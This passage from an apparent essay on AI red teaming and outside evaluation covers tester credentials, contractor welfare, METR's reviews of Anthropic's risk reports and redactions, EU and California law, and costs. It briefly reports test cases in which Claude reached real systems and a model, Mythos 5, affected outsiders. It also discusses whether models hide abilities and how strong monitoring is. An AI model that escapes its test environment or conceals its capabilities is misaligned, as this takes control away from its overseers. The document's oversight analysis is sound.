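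That may be reasonable for a certification in securing AI systems, which is a broader job than attacking them, but it would be a bad entry requirement for AI red teams. For the bank's agent that pays bills, a tester who has passed a 24-hour practical exam is probably a safer choice than one with a purely written qualification, because the practical exam is closer to the job. All the exams in the table come from the security side of the field, though, and none would show that a tester knows how a chatbot should talk to a customer in despair.

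### The people whom no exam fits

An AI red team may need a virologist one month and a debt counsellor the next. These people already have qualifications in their own fields, and an exam on prompt injection would not improve their expertise in those fields. The 2013 committee warned against a single set of requirements for distinct occupations, and noted that cybersecurity needs people who understand psychology, economics and how organisations work. CHECK's arrangement suggests a compromise in which the leader of an AI red team would have to prove that they can plan, contain and properly record a test, while the client would choose the other members for what they know.

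It would also leave room for talented amateurs, such as the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed. An entry requirement for every member would exclude many of them before they could show their ability.

Contractors do much of the routine work, and they have little use for a credential if they are paid by the task. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates to earn more, and an exam would not have stopped them. Paying them for their time, or paying extra for previously unreported kinds of failure, might have reduced the reuse.

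The material can also harm the people who read it. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to train a filter. A red teamer who tests whether a chatbot will produce such descriptions has to read them too, and has to keep trying until it does. An employee can usually ask a manager for a different task, but a contractor may worry that asking will mean getting no more work.

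Accrediting firms suits this problem better than certifying individuals, because firms set the working conditions. A scheme like CREST's could make firms follow Sinha and colleagues' advice to limit testers' exposure and offer help afterwards. It could also require firms to warn testers about the material and let them refuse a subject without losing pay. These protections could also improve the results, since an exhausted or upset tester will probably miss things.

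### Who pays, who sees and who can publish

A contractor who depends on one developer for work has a reason to judge its systems leniently. The same problem arose with the laboratories that vendors hired to evaluate their products under the Common Criteria, and with the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. AI developers use four kinds of testers, who differ in what they can see and what they can say about it.

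| Tester | Access | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | potentially everything, including unreleased models and records of their training | salary from the developer | the developer decides |
| Hired outsider | whatever the contract allows | usually a fee from the developer | depends on the contract, which may let the developer veto or redact |
| Government institute | whatever the developer agrees to or the law requires | public money | the institute decides, within secrecy rules and its agreements with developers |
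| Unpaid researcher | usually only the public product | none, or a bounty | free to publish, but may lose an account or face a lawsuit |

Red teamers with more access to a developer's systems and records are usually less free to disclose what they learn. An in-house team might know that a safeguard failed in training but be unable to tell anyone outside the company. An unpaid researcher can publicise a jailbreak but can't see whether the developer already knew about it.

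Government institutes could in principle have good access to models without depending on developers for funding. The UK institute published a report on the test in which Mythos 5 affected outsiders, even though the report reflected badly on the institute's own precautions. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill for early access has something to lose by offending them, and one that answers to ministers may have political reasons to keep quiet.

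### What METR could conclude, and what the public could see

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In these reviews, METR judges the developer's whole argument that its models are safe enough, which is broader than red teaming. The reviews are useful here because METR has published the terms on which it worked.

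In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argued that the models were probably not hiding any strong abilities. It considered severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed "very unlikely", and thought its safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining ways a model could do great harm.

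*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of this argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

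METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. That reason gets weaker with every improvement in the models, whereas a safeguard might still work on next year's model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

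The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review corrected the public's impression, but readers have to take METR's word for how serious the examples were.

An earlier review shows that an outsider can help just by checking a company's reasoning, even when the outsider agrees with the conclusion. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR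 still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

By November METR had much more access. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive additional data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

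*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how the two versions differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the company's estimate was to two.

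In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside can check. METR had seen far more than it had in October, but the public could follow less of its reasoning.

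Outside review can also lead a developer to find problems it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. While collecting material for METR, staff came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### Is METR independent enough?

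In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at Anthropic. Syzov (2026), in an article in Ukrainian for the news site Internetua, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

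These terms are much better than those of the earlier review, and narrower than the terms METR reported for its November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It will take a few more reports to show which terms apply in practice.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its regulator, whereas Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

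METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. But METR still lacks authority because, unlike the Navy's submarine red team, it has no senior official behind it who can order changes.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a different remedy. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good. A company would then gain little by hiring a friendly one. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing", because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that evaluators should therefore act more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for evidence, than like auditors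 with a checklist.

Publishing the evidence is the strongest answer to doubts about METR's friendships, because readers who can see it don't have to rely on the reviewer's independence. But this depends on the developer allowing publication, and the November assessment shows how much a developer may hold back. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told TechCrunch that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

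### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest towards requiring outside testing. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models do adversarial testing, but lets them use their own staff. A code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds that qualified, independent outsiders should also evaluate these models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

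The second exception makes qualifications matter in law. A developer can more easily say that it found no qualified evaluators if the field never agrees on who counts as qualified, but there will be a real shortage if the field sets the standard too high. Under the code, developers should also give some independent evaluators free access after release, and should not retaliate against those who follow its conditions. But the detailed results go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

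California's 2025 law on powerful models requires disclosure, not testing. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by stating that none were, though this may embarrass a company whose competitors can name theirs. Anthropic mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge leaves the choice of evaluator and most of the terms to the company.

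### Secrets and costs

Developers object that outsiders could leak information. Anthropic says some of its evidence would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to keep evaluators out, because six evaluators with company laptops add little to the risk from the thousands of employees who already have them.

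The two kinds of secret also deserve different treatment. Instructions for getting round a safeguard should stay private at least until the developer has fixed the safeguard. Anthropic said the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves a commercial interest, although a company that fears a race to build more powerful AI could also defend it on safety grounds. Outsiders can't tell which of these was the reason for a particular redaction, so it helps to let the evaluator comment on whether it was justified.

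Secrecy doesn't always prevent useful reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the result. Any bank could require its red team to include such a statement.

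Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. A leading developer can easily afford six visitors, but a start-up may not be able to pay for an outside red team before every update, and requiring one could leave the market to the largest firms. The EU code's exception for models as safe as earlier ones partly addresses this. Developers could also pay into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to choose and pay the evaluators. This would spread the cost and stop each developer from picking its own examiner, though the evaluators might become as slow and demanding as those who applied the Orange Book.

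The bank can give its testers some independence at almost no cost. The team that built the chatbot should not choose the testers, set their deadline or edit their report. A senior manager outside that team could do all three and send the report to the bank's board before the builders can soften it.
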